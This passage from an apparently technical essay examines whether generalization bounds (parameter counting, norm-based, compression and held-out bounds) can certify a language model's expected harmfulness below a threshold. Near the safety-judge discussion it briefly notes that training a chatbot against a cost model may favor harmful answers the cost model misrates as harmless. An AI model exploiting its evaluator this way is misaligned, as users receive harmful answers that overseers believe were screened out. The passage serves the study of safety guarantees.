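Developers often train only a small adapter and leave the original model unchanged. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. With a rank of 16, adapting two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes 8.4 million parameters. Only the adapter counts towards |Π|, provided the original model does not depend on the training prompts. The bound is then about 22, which is still vacuous.

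| Trained parameters | Log of the class size | Gap bound with 100,000 prompts | Prompts for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, at 16 bits | 89 | 0.02 | 18,000 |
| 8.4 million, at 16 bits | 9.3 × 10⁷ | 22 | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 7 billion, at 2 bits | 9.7 × 10⁹ | 220 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| 7 billion, at 16 bits | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ | 620 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1 trillion, at 16 bits | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 7,400 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The first row corresponds to the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained only eight parameters of a language model. The bound would be useful with so few trained parameters.

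Counting settings overstates the number of different policies, because some settings give identical behavior. For example, reordering the hidden units within a layer doesn't change the network's output if their connections move with them. But in a network with 32 layers of 11,000 hidden units, counting all such reorderings as one policy lowers ln|Π| by only about 3 million, out of 78 billion.

A training cost of exactly 0 reduces the number of prompts needed by more. A policy with an expected cost of ε or more has a cost of 0 on a random prompt with probability at most 1 − ε, so it has a cost of 0 on all N prompts with probability at most exp(−Nε). By a union bound, (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/ε prompts are enough. For seven billion parameters and ε = 0.05, this is 1.6 × 10¹² prompts, a tenth of the earlier figure.

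In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove a bound of this kind for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They also study an idealized learner that, unlike real training, tries random parameter settings until one fits all the training data. This learner favors functions that many settings produce, so a large model needs fewer examples to learn something simple. But the bound still contains a term equal to the vocabulary size times the model's width. With 50,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit parameters, that term alone requires about 45 billion prompts for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

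### Counting patterns of costs

On the 2N prompts of the VC bound, there are at most 2^(2N) different strings of costs, however many parameters the model has. If the class can produce all of them, substituting this number for (2N)^d in the formula of Chamon and colleagues gives, for costs between 0 and 1,

ζ ≈ √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18

This is far below 620 but still vacuous, and adding prompts does not help as long as the class can fit every pattern on them. A sharper proof would not help either, because a class this rich contains the policy that memorizes its training prompts, so the largest gap in the class really is close to 1.

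With 100,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a value below 1 only if the VC dimension is at most about 8,200. A gap of 0.05 requires a VC dimension of at most 20.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that a transformer with W parameters and L layers, reading T tokens, has a VC dimension of at most order LW·log(TW). They also construct transformers that nearly reach this bound. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 7 × 10¹² for a transformer with seven billion parameters and 32 layers reading 1,000 tokens.

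The theorem assumes exact real-valued parameters and a simplified form of attention. With 16-bit parameters, the VC dimension cannot exceed the total number of bits, 1.12 × 10¹¹, because b bits can specify at most 2^b policies, and producing every pattern on d prompts takes at least 2^d. Both limits are far too high to give a useful generalization bound.

### Why constraints are harder than accuracy

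A loose bound on prediction quality can still be informative if it is clearly below the loss from random guessing, which is 15.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 50,000. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) call a bound on next-token prediction vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. A bound on a constraint has to be below the constraint's threshold, which may be only a few percent. The number of prompts needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 900 times as many prompts as a tolerance of 0.3.

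Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove accuracy bounds for compressed models that are within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracies. That is a good result for accuracy, but even a gap of 6 points is larger than a threshold of 5%.

Data are also scarcer for cost constraints than for next-token prediction. Lotfi and colleagues use a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, with a next-token prediction loss for each. If the tokens were independent, the union bound for seven billion 16-bit parameters would be 0.18 for a loss between 0 and 1. A cost model gives only one score for a whole response. In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, sampling more responses per prompt can at most halve the penalty, and any further reduction requires more prompts.

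If the constraint covers only safety-relevant prompts, most of the training set may not count. If 2% of the 100,000 prompts are safety-relevant, only 2,000 count, and the bound is about 4,400 for the full model and 150 for the adapter.

The bound is proportional to the range of the score, and a learned cost score can have a much wider range than accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1. For a score clipped to between −10 and 10, the adapter's bound with 2,000 prompts rises from 150 to about 3,000. Dividing the scores and the threshold by 20 would bring the bound back to 150, but it would also shrink the distance between them by the same factor.

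### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks can use all this capacity in practice. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories. Nothing learned from random labels carries over to new images, so a network can only memorize them.

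An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network again reached 100% in training, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, another network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for random labels.

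The two Inception networks have the same policy class, number of training images and training accuracy, so a bound that depends only on these gives the same value for both. That value must be at least 0.90 to hold for the network trained on random labels, which makes it far too loose for the other network, whose gap is 0.14.

The experiment also comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. A class that can fit any random labels has the maximum Rademacher complexity, which makes the bound vacuous.

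Regularization did not explain why the network generalized. Together, weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping of the images raised the test accuracy to 89.05%. But Inception could still fit random labels with weight decay turned on, and it generalized fairly well without either method. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions with 2n + d parameters. For 100,000 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, that is about 204,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in the adapter above.

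*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still draws the same conclusion from these experiments, that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple model class.

### Keeping only what training finds

A network that can memorize random labels may still learn something simple when the labels are real. So after the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to restrict the class to the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, such as those with small weights or close to the starting point.

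Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as many images, the error fell by about 63% and the bounds became nearly five times larger. The bounds grew despite the division by √m because the weights moved further from their starting point and the product of the layers' norms increased. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

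They then proved that for some problems, two-sided uniform convergence gives no useful bound for any choice of class. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1. Each input has a signal part, 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a noise part, which has a squared length of about 32 and many more dimensions than there are training examples. The classifier's weights start at zero, and one gradient step sets them to the sum of y times the input over all training examples.

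Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The scores are roughly:

- 4 on a new input, because the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing
- 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example, because the classifier has absorbed that example's noise
- 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example whose noise has the opposite sign

The classifier is therefore right on almost all new inputs but wrong on every training example when that example's noise is reversed. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the real one.

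A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of datasets, but it must hold for every classifier on all the others. If δ is at most 1/4, those others include some dataset and its reversal. The classifier trained on the original dataset has an error of 1 on the reversal and an expected error of at most some small ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns, all with an expected error of at most ε.

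Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

The example matters less for a cost constraint. Its large discrepancy arises where the sample error is far above the expected error, and a developer only needs to rule out a sample error far below the expected error. Every classifier in the restricted class has an expected error of at most ε, so a one-sided bound for this class could be very small, though establishing which classifiers belong to the class already requires knowing their expected errors. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but they say that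 existing techniques are hard to make one-sided. The result also does not rule out that uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization.

The example also doesn't contradict classical learning theory, in which a class of classifiers is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this result concerns learnability in general, and that uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

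### Norm-based bounds for transformers

Norm-based bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices instead of the number of parameters. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved one for transformers that does not grow with the length of the text. They suggested that it could be meaningful where bounds that count parameters are not.

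Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, compare this bound with an earlier one by Edelman and colleagues and with their own. Both older bounds contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C measures how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. With C = 2 and 32 layers, this factor is about four billion. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, prove bounds in which the error shrinks faster with more data, but their norm-based bound for several layers still contains a product of weight norms over the layers.

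Even without amplification, the norms are large. If a model's 32 layers have 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices with independent random entries of standard deviation 1/128, each matrix has a spectral norm of about 1, meaning that it stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 1. But Trauger and Tewari use a norm that sums the absolute values of all the entries, which gives about 105,000 per matrix. With C = 1 and 100,000 prompts, the leading term is about 60,000 in their bound and about 1,200 in the bound of Edelman and colleagues.

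Sakai and Imaizumi remove the exponential factor when only the spectral norms are limited. Their leading term is then N√L/√n, where N is the width of the model and n the number of prompts. For the same model this is 73, or about 310 with the logarithmic factor for texts of 1,000 tokens. These figures leave out other constants. The bound improves little on counting parameters, because N²L is one third of the number of parameters in their simplified transformer.

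Low-rank weight matrices give smaller values, with a leading term of √(rLN/n) for rank r. But even if every matrix had rank 1, this term would be 1.14 before constants and logarithms.

These figures use invented weights. Sakai and Imaizumi calculated the bounds' leading terms from the real weights of a family of trained BERT models, all with far fewer than seven billion parameters. Their term grew more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues, but they compared only growth rates and warn that the full bounds are probably vacuous even for these models. Their method can measure each matrix by its rank or by its norms, and it selected the rank for every matrix. It is therefore doubtful that norm-based bounds would do better with the real weights of a much larger model.

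### When no bound can be tight

A bound with a useless value could still rank models correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this with more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. Some measures looked promising and others failed badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures across many training settings and found that each had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

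*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a general limit that may explain part of this. If a class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no formula that uses only the class, the training set and the trained model can estimate the true error to within about 1/8 for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Unless such a formula fails on very simple algorithms, it fails for roughly half of all combinations of an algorithm that fits the training data and a distribution from a simple family.

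The argument compares two learners on d inputs for which the class can produce every labeling. The true labeling is chosen at random, and at least half of the inputs do not appear in the training set. One learner ignores the data and happens to return the true labeling, so its error is 0. The other picks at random among all labelings that fit the training data. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its error is at least about 1/4. Both learners can return the same model from the same training set. The formula then gives the same value for both, and that value is off by at least about 1/8 for one of them. When d is much larger than the training set, this minimum discrepancy rises to 1/4, many times a threshold of a few percent.

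The theorem concerns classification, where the labels of unseen inputs are unknown. A developer with a cost model can score any response but does not know which prompts users will send. The ambiguity is still similar, because 100,000 harmless answers to training prompts could come from a policy that is harmless on nearly everything users send or from one that has memorized those prompts.

Gastpar and colleagues show that even a bound that takes the training algorithm into account cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain families of tasks well. In one of their examples, with 11 possible labels, the trained model is either perfect or wrong on 91% of inputs. In that case, no estimate based on the algorithm and the training set is guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true error with probability above about 0.6.

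These results do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular model. A bound can be tight under suitable assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating them explicitly. They also note that their limit does not apply to a validation set, because its examples were not used in training.

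## Bounds computed from how far a trained model can be compressed

The union bound for a finite class gives every policy an equal share of the failure probability δ. A developer can instead give some policies a larger share, which tightens the bound for those policies and loosens it for the others. Compression bounds give the larger shares to policies that take few bits to write down. Almost all the non-vacuous bounds computed from training data for large language models are compression bounds.

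### Unequal shares of the failure probability

Before drawing any prompts, the developer fixes a code, which assigns a string of bits to every policy in Π. No string may be the beginning of another, so a decoder can always tell where a string ends. The share of the failure probability for policy π is then δ · 2^(−L(π)), where L(π) is the length of its string.

These shares add up to at most δ. To see why, suppose we flip a fair coin and write down the results as bits until they spell one of the strings. The string for π comes up with probability 2^(−L(π)). Only one string can come up, because none is the beginning of another, so the probabilities sum to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

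Hoeffding's inequality does the rest. Setting exp(−2Nε²) equal to each policy's share and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + √( (L(π)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

The term L(π)·ln 2 replaces ln|Π|. If all the strings have the same length, the bound is the same as the earlier one for a finite class. Otherwise ε differs from policy to policy, and the developer calculates it after training from the compressed size of the trained policy. A compressed file doesn't mark its own end, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) adds 2·ln C to the numerator for a file of C bits.

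This bound can differ between policies for which the earlier bounds were the same. The policy that refuses 600 memorized prompts out of a million needs about 7,300 bits to store the list of those prompts, so with 600 training prompts its bound is still vacuous. A simple policy in the same class can have a short string and a useful bound. Similarly, an image network of Zhang and colleagues that has memorized random labels for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 must contain the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits, and this alone makes ε greater than 1. A network trained on the true labels may compress much further.

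As with adapters in the previous section, only information that depends on the training prompts counts toward the compressed size, so the decoder can already contain the architecture, the random seeds and the pretrained model. Choices made after seeing the data also count. For example, picking the best of eight ways to compress the model adds three bits.

Compression bounds are a special case of PAC-Bayes theory. The developer fixes a probability distribution P over policies, the *prior*, before seeing the data. Training may return a distribution Q, the *posterior*, from which the system draws a policy at random. The penalty then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. If Q puts all its weight on one policy π, the divergence is ln(1/P(π)), which equals L(π)·ln 2 when P(π) = 2^(−L(π)). The bound remains valid even if the prior is a poor guess about which policy training will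 find, but it is looser.

### A budget of about 700 bits

With 100,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the previous section's limit for a gap of 0.05 was 717 bits. For a compressed file, the limit drops to 698 bits, or less than 90 bytes, because the bound must also allow for marking where the file ends.

The budget is larger when the training cost is low, because an average of costs that are nearly all 0 varies less between samples. If the training cost is exactly 0, the faster rate from the previous section allows about 7,200 bits for an expected cost of at most 0.05. For low but positive training costs, there is a bound in between:

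kl(Ĵ, J) ≤ ( L·ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2N))/δ) ) / N

Here kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and the upper limit on J is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. With a training cost of 0.02, the budget for a gap of 0.05 is about 3,800 bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to certify models that judge whether answers are safe.

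One way to stay within 700 bits is to keep the weights fixed and search for a good system prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes 15.6 bits, so the budget covers about 45 tokens. A code that gives shorter strings to natural-sounding text would allow longer prompts of that kind. Similarly, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a prior that treats all prompts alike can make the bound vacuous, especially with little data, because there are so many possible prompts.

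Another option is to train very few numbers. Lamb and colleagues adapt a judge with eight billion parameters by training one number for each of its 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. The usual storage method adds a 16-bit scale for each layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total to 80 bits.

### Bounds for pretraining, counted in documents

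Researchers first computed compression bounds for language models on next-token prediction. Lotfi and colleagues treated each training document as one independent observation. The loss was the average number of bits needed to encode a token, where a token that the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This loss has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, which keeps every probability above zero and the loss within a known range.

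The models have short codes because they were trained with a method called SubLoRA. The weights start from random values that can be reproduced from a seed. Training changes them only through low-rank updates, as in LoRA, and the entries of those updates are a fixed random projection of a much shorter vector. Only that vector goes into the code, after its entries are rounded to a few possible values.

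For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong was 96.41%. Both are non-vacuous, and similar bounds held for models of up to 849 million parameters. But the compressed model was too poor to deploy. It had a loss of 10.53 bits on validation data and often produced ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous.

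### Bounds counted in tokens

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. Tokens in a document are not independent, but the difference between each token's loss and its conditional expectation has mean zero given the preceding text. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences of this kind. In their later paper, Lotfi and colleagues used Azuma's inequality to replace the number of documents in the bound with the number of tokens.

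With 1.2 trillion tokens, two bits per parameter is short enough that the bounds could be computed for existing models after rounding their weights. For LLaMA2-7B, the bounds were 4.28 bits per token and a 47.50% rate of first-choice errors. For LLaMA2-70B, they were 6.39 bits and 58.26%. The larger model predicts better, but its code is ten times longer. By the formula above, the code adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound for the smaller model and about 20 for the larger one.

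*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by measuring how much the loss varies. Let 𝒞 be the length of the code in nats (bits times ln 2) divided by the number of tokens. The main penalty, which grows with √𝒞 in the earlier bound, becomes 𝒞·ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, and √𝒞 appears only with smaller factors.

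They work out a typical case with 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, which makes 𝒞 about 1/9. The penalty then has four parts:

- 1.2 nats from 𝒞·ln V
- 0.03 from the variation in the loss
- 0.5 from mixing in random guesses
- 0.1 from rounding the weights

The total penalty is about 1.8 nats per token, nearly as large as the training loss of around 2 nats. The bound is still far from vacuous, because random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

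Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it failed to compress properly. The bound improved with model size. They also estimated the information in a model from its training curve and found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. This would make the bounds improve faster with scale, but the estimate is not the length of an actual code. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Requential Coding* as a heuristic that does not provide a valid way to compress and decompress the model.

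Qiu and colleagues construct an explicit code that avoids storing the parameters. A student model generates candidate batches of text from random numbers that a decoder can reproduce. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects the candidate the student trains on, and the code stores only that candidate's number. When the two models nearly agree, an early candidate is usually suitable, so its number takes few bits to store. For language models trained with the best balance of model size and data, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and it gives the tightest token-level bounds so far for models with billions of parameters.

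One bit per parameter is still far too much for a constraint on 100,000 prompts. A model with seven billion parameters would need ten million times the 700-bit budget, and its bound would be about 156. The student could start from a pretrained model, so that only fine-tuning counts toward the length. But the overhead in Qiu and colleagues' length formula is up to 5.2 bits per training step, which could use up the budget in fewer than 140 steps.

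### Why more tokens do not help with new prompts

A bound for a cost constraint should count prompts rather than tokens. For a policy with a code of 7,726 bits, trained on 100,000 prompts with responses of 500 tokens each, counting prompts gives a gap of 0.16, whereas counting the 50 million tokens would give 0.007.

The second figure would bound a different quantity, because the token-level theorem limits the average loss over the contexts *in the training set* when only the next token is drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues state that it ensures generalization on contexts seen in training but not on others. A chatbot's context includes the prompt, so the theorem covers randomness in the responses but not in the prompts.

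A token-level bound on the cost of the policy that memorizes its training prompts would be close to 0, which is correct for those prompts but not for new ones.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that their quantity is still informative about generalization, because many different tokens can follow most contexts and a model therefore cannot do well by storing the ones it saw. They estimated the quantity for several GPT-2 models and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy and a 99.1% correlation with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on other datasets. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary language models. But a bound on a constraint has to rule out a model that has learned to behave differently on familiar prompts, and this evidence does not guarantee that.

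Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds also cover only this token-level gap. They add that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than bounding its loss on existing text. A harmfulness constraint applies to generated text, so it needs a bound on the model's own responses, with prompts rather than tokens as the unit.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

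Zhu and colleagues prove such a bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. The reward depends on a response that the policy samples, whereas the loss in the pretraining bounds is fixed once the model and the text are given.

The *Gumbel-max* method closes this gap. At each step, a language model gives every token v a score ℓᵥ, and ordinary sampling at temperature τ picks v with probability proportional to exp(ℓᵥ/τ). An equivalent procedure draws a random number ξᵥ for every token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest ℓᵥ/τ + ξᵥ. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely one is picked only if its random number exceeds the other's by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, which happens with probability 0.1.

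The random numbers no longer depend on the policy. The developer can treat a prompt and its random numbers as one input, which the policy maps deterministically to a response. Bounds for deterministic models then apply, even if training has adapted the policy to particular random numbers.

For N prompts, K responses to each, and rewards with a range of R, their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's expected reward is at least its average reward on the sample minus

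R · (1 + 1/√K) · √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

where C is the size of the compressed policy in bits. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality once to the prompts and once to the responses, and adds the two errors. The factor 1 + 1/√K is unnecessary. A single application to the average reward on each prompt covers both kinds of randomness, as in the bound for one policy fixed in advance. With the 64 responses per prompt that Zhu and colleagues use, removing the factor would make the penalty 11% smaller.

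### Training a policy that fits in 8,000 bits

The theorem doesn't restrict how training finds the policy, so Zhu and colleagues use a large adapter for the search and a tiny one for the result. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and proceed in three stages:

1. Train a teacher with ordinary LoRA at rank 64.
2. Train a student to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own responses, and at every token the training signal is the difference between the two models' probabilities.
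3. Round the student's trained numbers to one of five levels and compress the result.

The student uses TinyLoRA, which builds the update to each weight matrix as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients. Each of the 249 weight matrices has 16 coefficients, which makes 3,984 numbers to store. Many of them round to the same level, so they compress to less than two bits each on average. In the programming domain, over 80% round to a single level near zero.

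The table lists the code lengths and the penalties that follow from the theorem at δ = 0.05. The last penalty is included because Zhu and colleagues estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 randomly chosen prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Penalty from the theorem (points) | Penalty for estimating accuracy (points) | Total gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
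| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

These totals match the reported range of 6 to 11 points. (The true gaps may be about half a point larger. Zhu and colleagues tried ten numbers of rounding levels and kept the one with the best bound. They count four bits for this choice in the code, but the penalty for estimating accuracy assumes that they fixed the policy before choosing the 4,096 prompts.)

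The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy, so the bounds prove that the students learned something that generalizes to new problems. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning, instead of training it to imitate a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average.

The teacher and student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 different prompts in each domain. At least 94% of the prompts counted in the bound were therefore not used in training. The theorem allows counting them, but if only the 25,600 were counted, its penalty would be 24 to 37 points. Testing the finished student on 4,096 of the unused prompts would give a gap of about 2 points without any compression.

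### Ordinary adapters

Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1, however coarsely Zhu and colleagues rounded its parameters. For example, the adapter with 8.4 million parameters from the previous section still has a gap of 3.6 at two bits per parameter and with 456,285 prompts. Rank-1 LoRA on a smaller base model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave bounds slightly better than random guessing but still lower than the accuracy of the untrained model.

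*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports non-vacuous token-level bounds for ordinary LoRA at rank 16. On a scale where random guessing is 1, they range from 0.918 for a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters to 0.822 for one with 70 billion. I don't think these figures are reliable. In an example with 2,000 documents, the thesis puts the main term of its formula at 0.18, but the values given for the adapter make it about 65. The stated training loss of the smaller model corresponds to about 9 nats per token. A working language model has around 2, and random guessing among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens gives 10.4. The thesis's document-level bounds are all above 1. Because the non-vacuous bounds are token-level, they wouldn't cover new prompts even if they were correct.

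Other results for LoRA give only a rate. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap shrinks like √(r/N) for rank r and N examples, up to constants and logarithms, and that this rate is the best possible for one natural distribution. For rank 16 and 100,000 examples, √(r/N) is 0.013, but bounding the gap of a particular model also requires the constants.

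### From accuracy to expected cost

Zhu and colleagues state their theorem for rewards, but it also applies to costs if we replace the reward with minus the cost. A policy's expected cost is then at most its training cost plus the same penalty. This requires no new assumptions as long as the cost is bounded and the same cost model scores responses during and after training.

The guarantee is much less useful for a cost, however, because a gap of 6 to 11 points exceeds a threshold of 5% even with a training cost of 0. (Zhu and colleagues attribute 7 to 8 points to the limited number of prompts in the three smaller domains, which their formula doesn't quite reproduce. That would also exceed the threshold.)

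This conclusion depends on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how low the training cost is. The kl bound does, and it is much tighter when that cost is near 0. The next table compares the two bounds for a policy with a training cost of 1% on 100,000 prompts, again with δ = 0.05.

| Code length (bits) | Limit on expected cost from Hoeffding's inequality | Limit from the kl bound |
|---|---|---|
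| 80 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 700 | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| 3,426 | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| 7,726 | 17.4% | 8.2% |

With 456,285 prompts, the kl bound for the longest code falls to 3.4%, so a compression bound could in principle establish a threshold of 5%. But we lack evidence that a policy this small can get its training cost down to 1% while remaining helpful. The developer would also need hundreds of thousands of prompts from the distribution that the constraint covers, and would have to measure the training cost on nearly all of them or add a further penalty to the bound for estimating it.

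No one appears to have published a compression bound on the expected harmfulness of a language model's own answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. These bounds are computed from sampled responses and do not cover new prompts.

The closest work is by Lamb and colleagues, who bound the error rate of a safety judge on answers from a fixed chatbot, using the same labeled answers for training and for the bound. Across five judge models and four datasets (including BeaverTails, a collection of answers labeled for safety), their 80-bit adapters always gave the tightest bounds. The tightness of the bounds depended more on the adapter's complexity than on the model's size.

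A bound on the judge's error rate also limits the expected cost of a system that blocks every answer the judge flags. Suppose the cost is 1 when a user receives a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the judge misclassifies it as safe, so the expected cost is at most the judge's error rate. This holds for a chatbot of any size, because only the judge's adapter depends on the labeled answers.

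However, Lamb and colleagues require the weights, system prompt, sampling procedure and distribution of prompts to stay the same after certification. Safe RLHF instead uses its cost model to train the chatbot, which changes the chatbot's answers and may favor harmful ones that the cost model rates as harmless. A bound on the cost model's errors computed before this training would not cover these new errors.

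## Guarantees from data kept out of training

Uniform convergence and compression bounds rely on a policy's results on the same prompts that trained it, so they have to account for every other policy that training might have returned. A developer can avoid this by setting aside some prompts, the *held-out set*, before training and using them only to score the finished policy. However training uses its own prompts, even if it memorizes them, the finished policy does not depend on the held-out set, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy applies.

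### What 4,000 prompts can establish

Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1, that δ = 0.05, and that the developer holds out 4,000 prompts. The expected cost then exceeds the held-out cost by at most

√( ln 20 / 8,000 ) ≈ 0.019

A policy with a held-out cost of 0.08 therefore meets a threshold of 0.10. The held-out margin does not depend on the size of the model, whereas the bound based on parameter count gave a margin of 620 for a model with seven billion parameters, even with 25 times as many prompts.

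Developers often want to choose among several finished models, such as versions saved at different points in training. If they train 1,000 candidates before scoring any of them on the held-out set, a union bound gives

√( (ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 8,000 ) ≈ 0.035

This covers all 1,000 models at once, so the developer can keep whichever has the lowest held-out cost. The union bound adds little to the margin here because it counts only the models training produced, not all those it could have produced. Even a million candidates would raise the margin only to 0.046.

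Hoeffding's inequality is loose when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that each cost is 0 or 1, with one response per prompt, and that none of the 4,000 answers is harmful. A policy with an expected cost of p achieves this with probability (1 − p)^4,000, which falls to 0.05 at p ≈ 0.00075. The upper limit on the expected cost is therefore about 0.00075, or 0.0025 for the best of 1,000 candidates. If 80 of the answers are harmful, the exact binomial calculation limits the expected cost to 2.4%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality. (Even a limit of 0.00075 allows 750 harmful answers per million.)

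### Testing on the same prompts again

The margin for 1,000 candidates assumes that no candidate depends on the held-out scores. But a developer may test a policy, see it fail, change the training, and test again on the same prompts. Each new policy then depends on the held-out scores through the earlier results.

For example, suppose a developer builds 1,000 policies, each of which refuses a random half of all possible prompts and answers the rest harmfully, so each has an expected cost of 0.5. The developer scores them on the 4,000 held-out prompts, keeps the 500 or so that score below 0.5, and builds a final policy that refuses a prompt whenever most of those 500 would. The final policy's cost is about 0.39 on the 4,000 prompts but 0.5 on new prompts. This gap of 0.11 is three times the margin for 1,000 candidates, although the final policy is the only one that was built using the scores.

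*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that an argument based on description length gives valid guarantees even when tests depend on earlier results. The argument relies on counting the policies the developer could end up testing. If the results so far determine the next policy, the count depends on how much each test reveals. The table applies this argument to 20 tests on 4,000 prompts, again with δ = 0.05 and costs of 0 or 1.

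| What the developer does | Possible policies | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Trains all 20 policies before testing any | 20 | 0.027 |
| Learns only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass | 20 | 0.027 |
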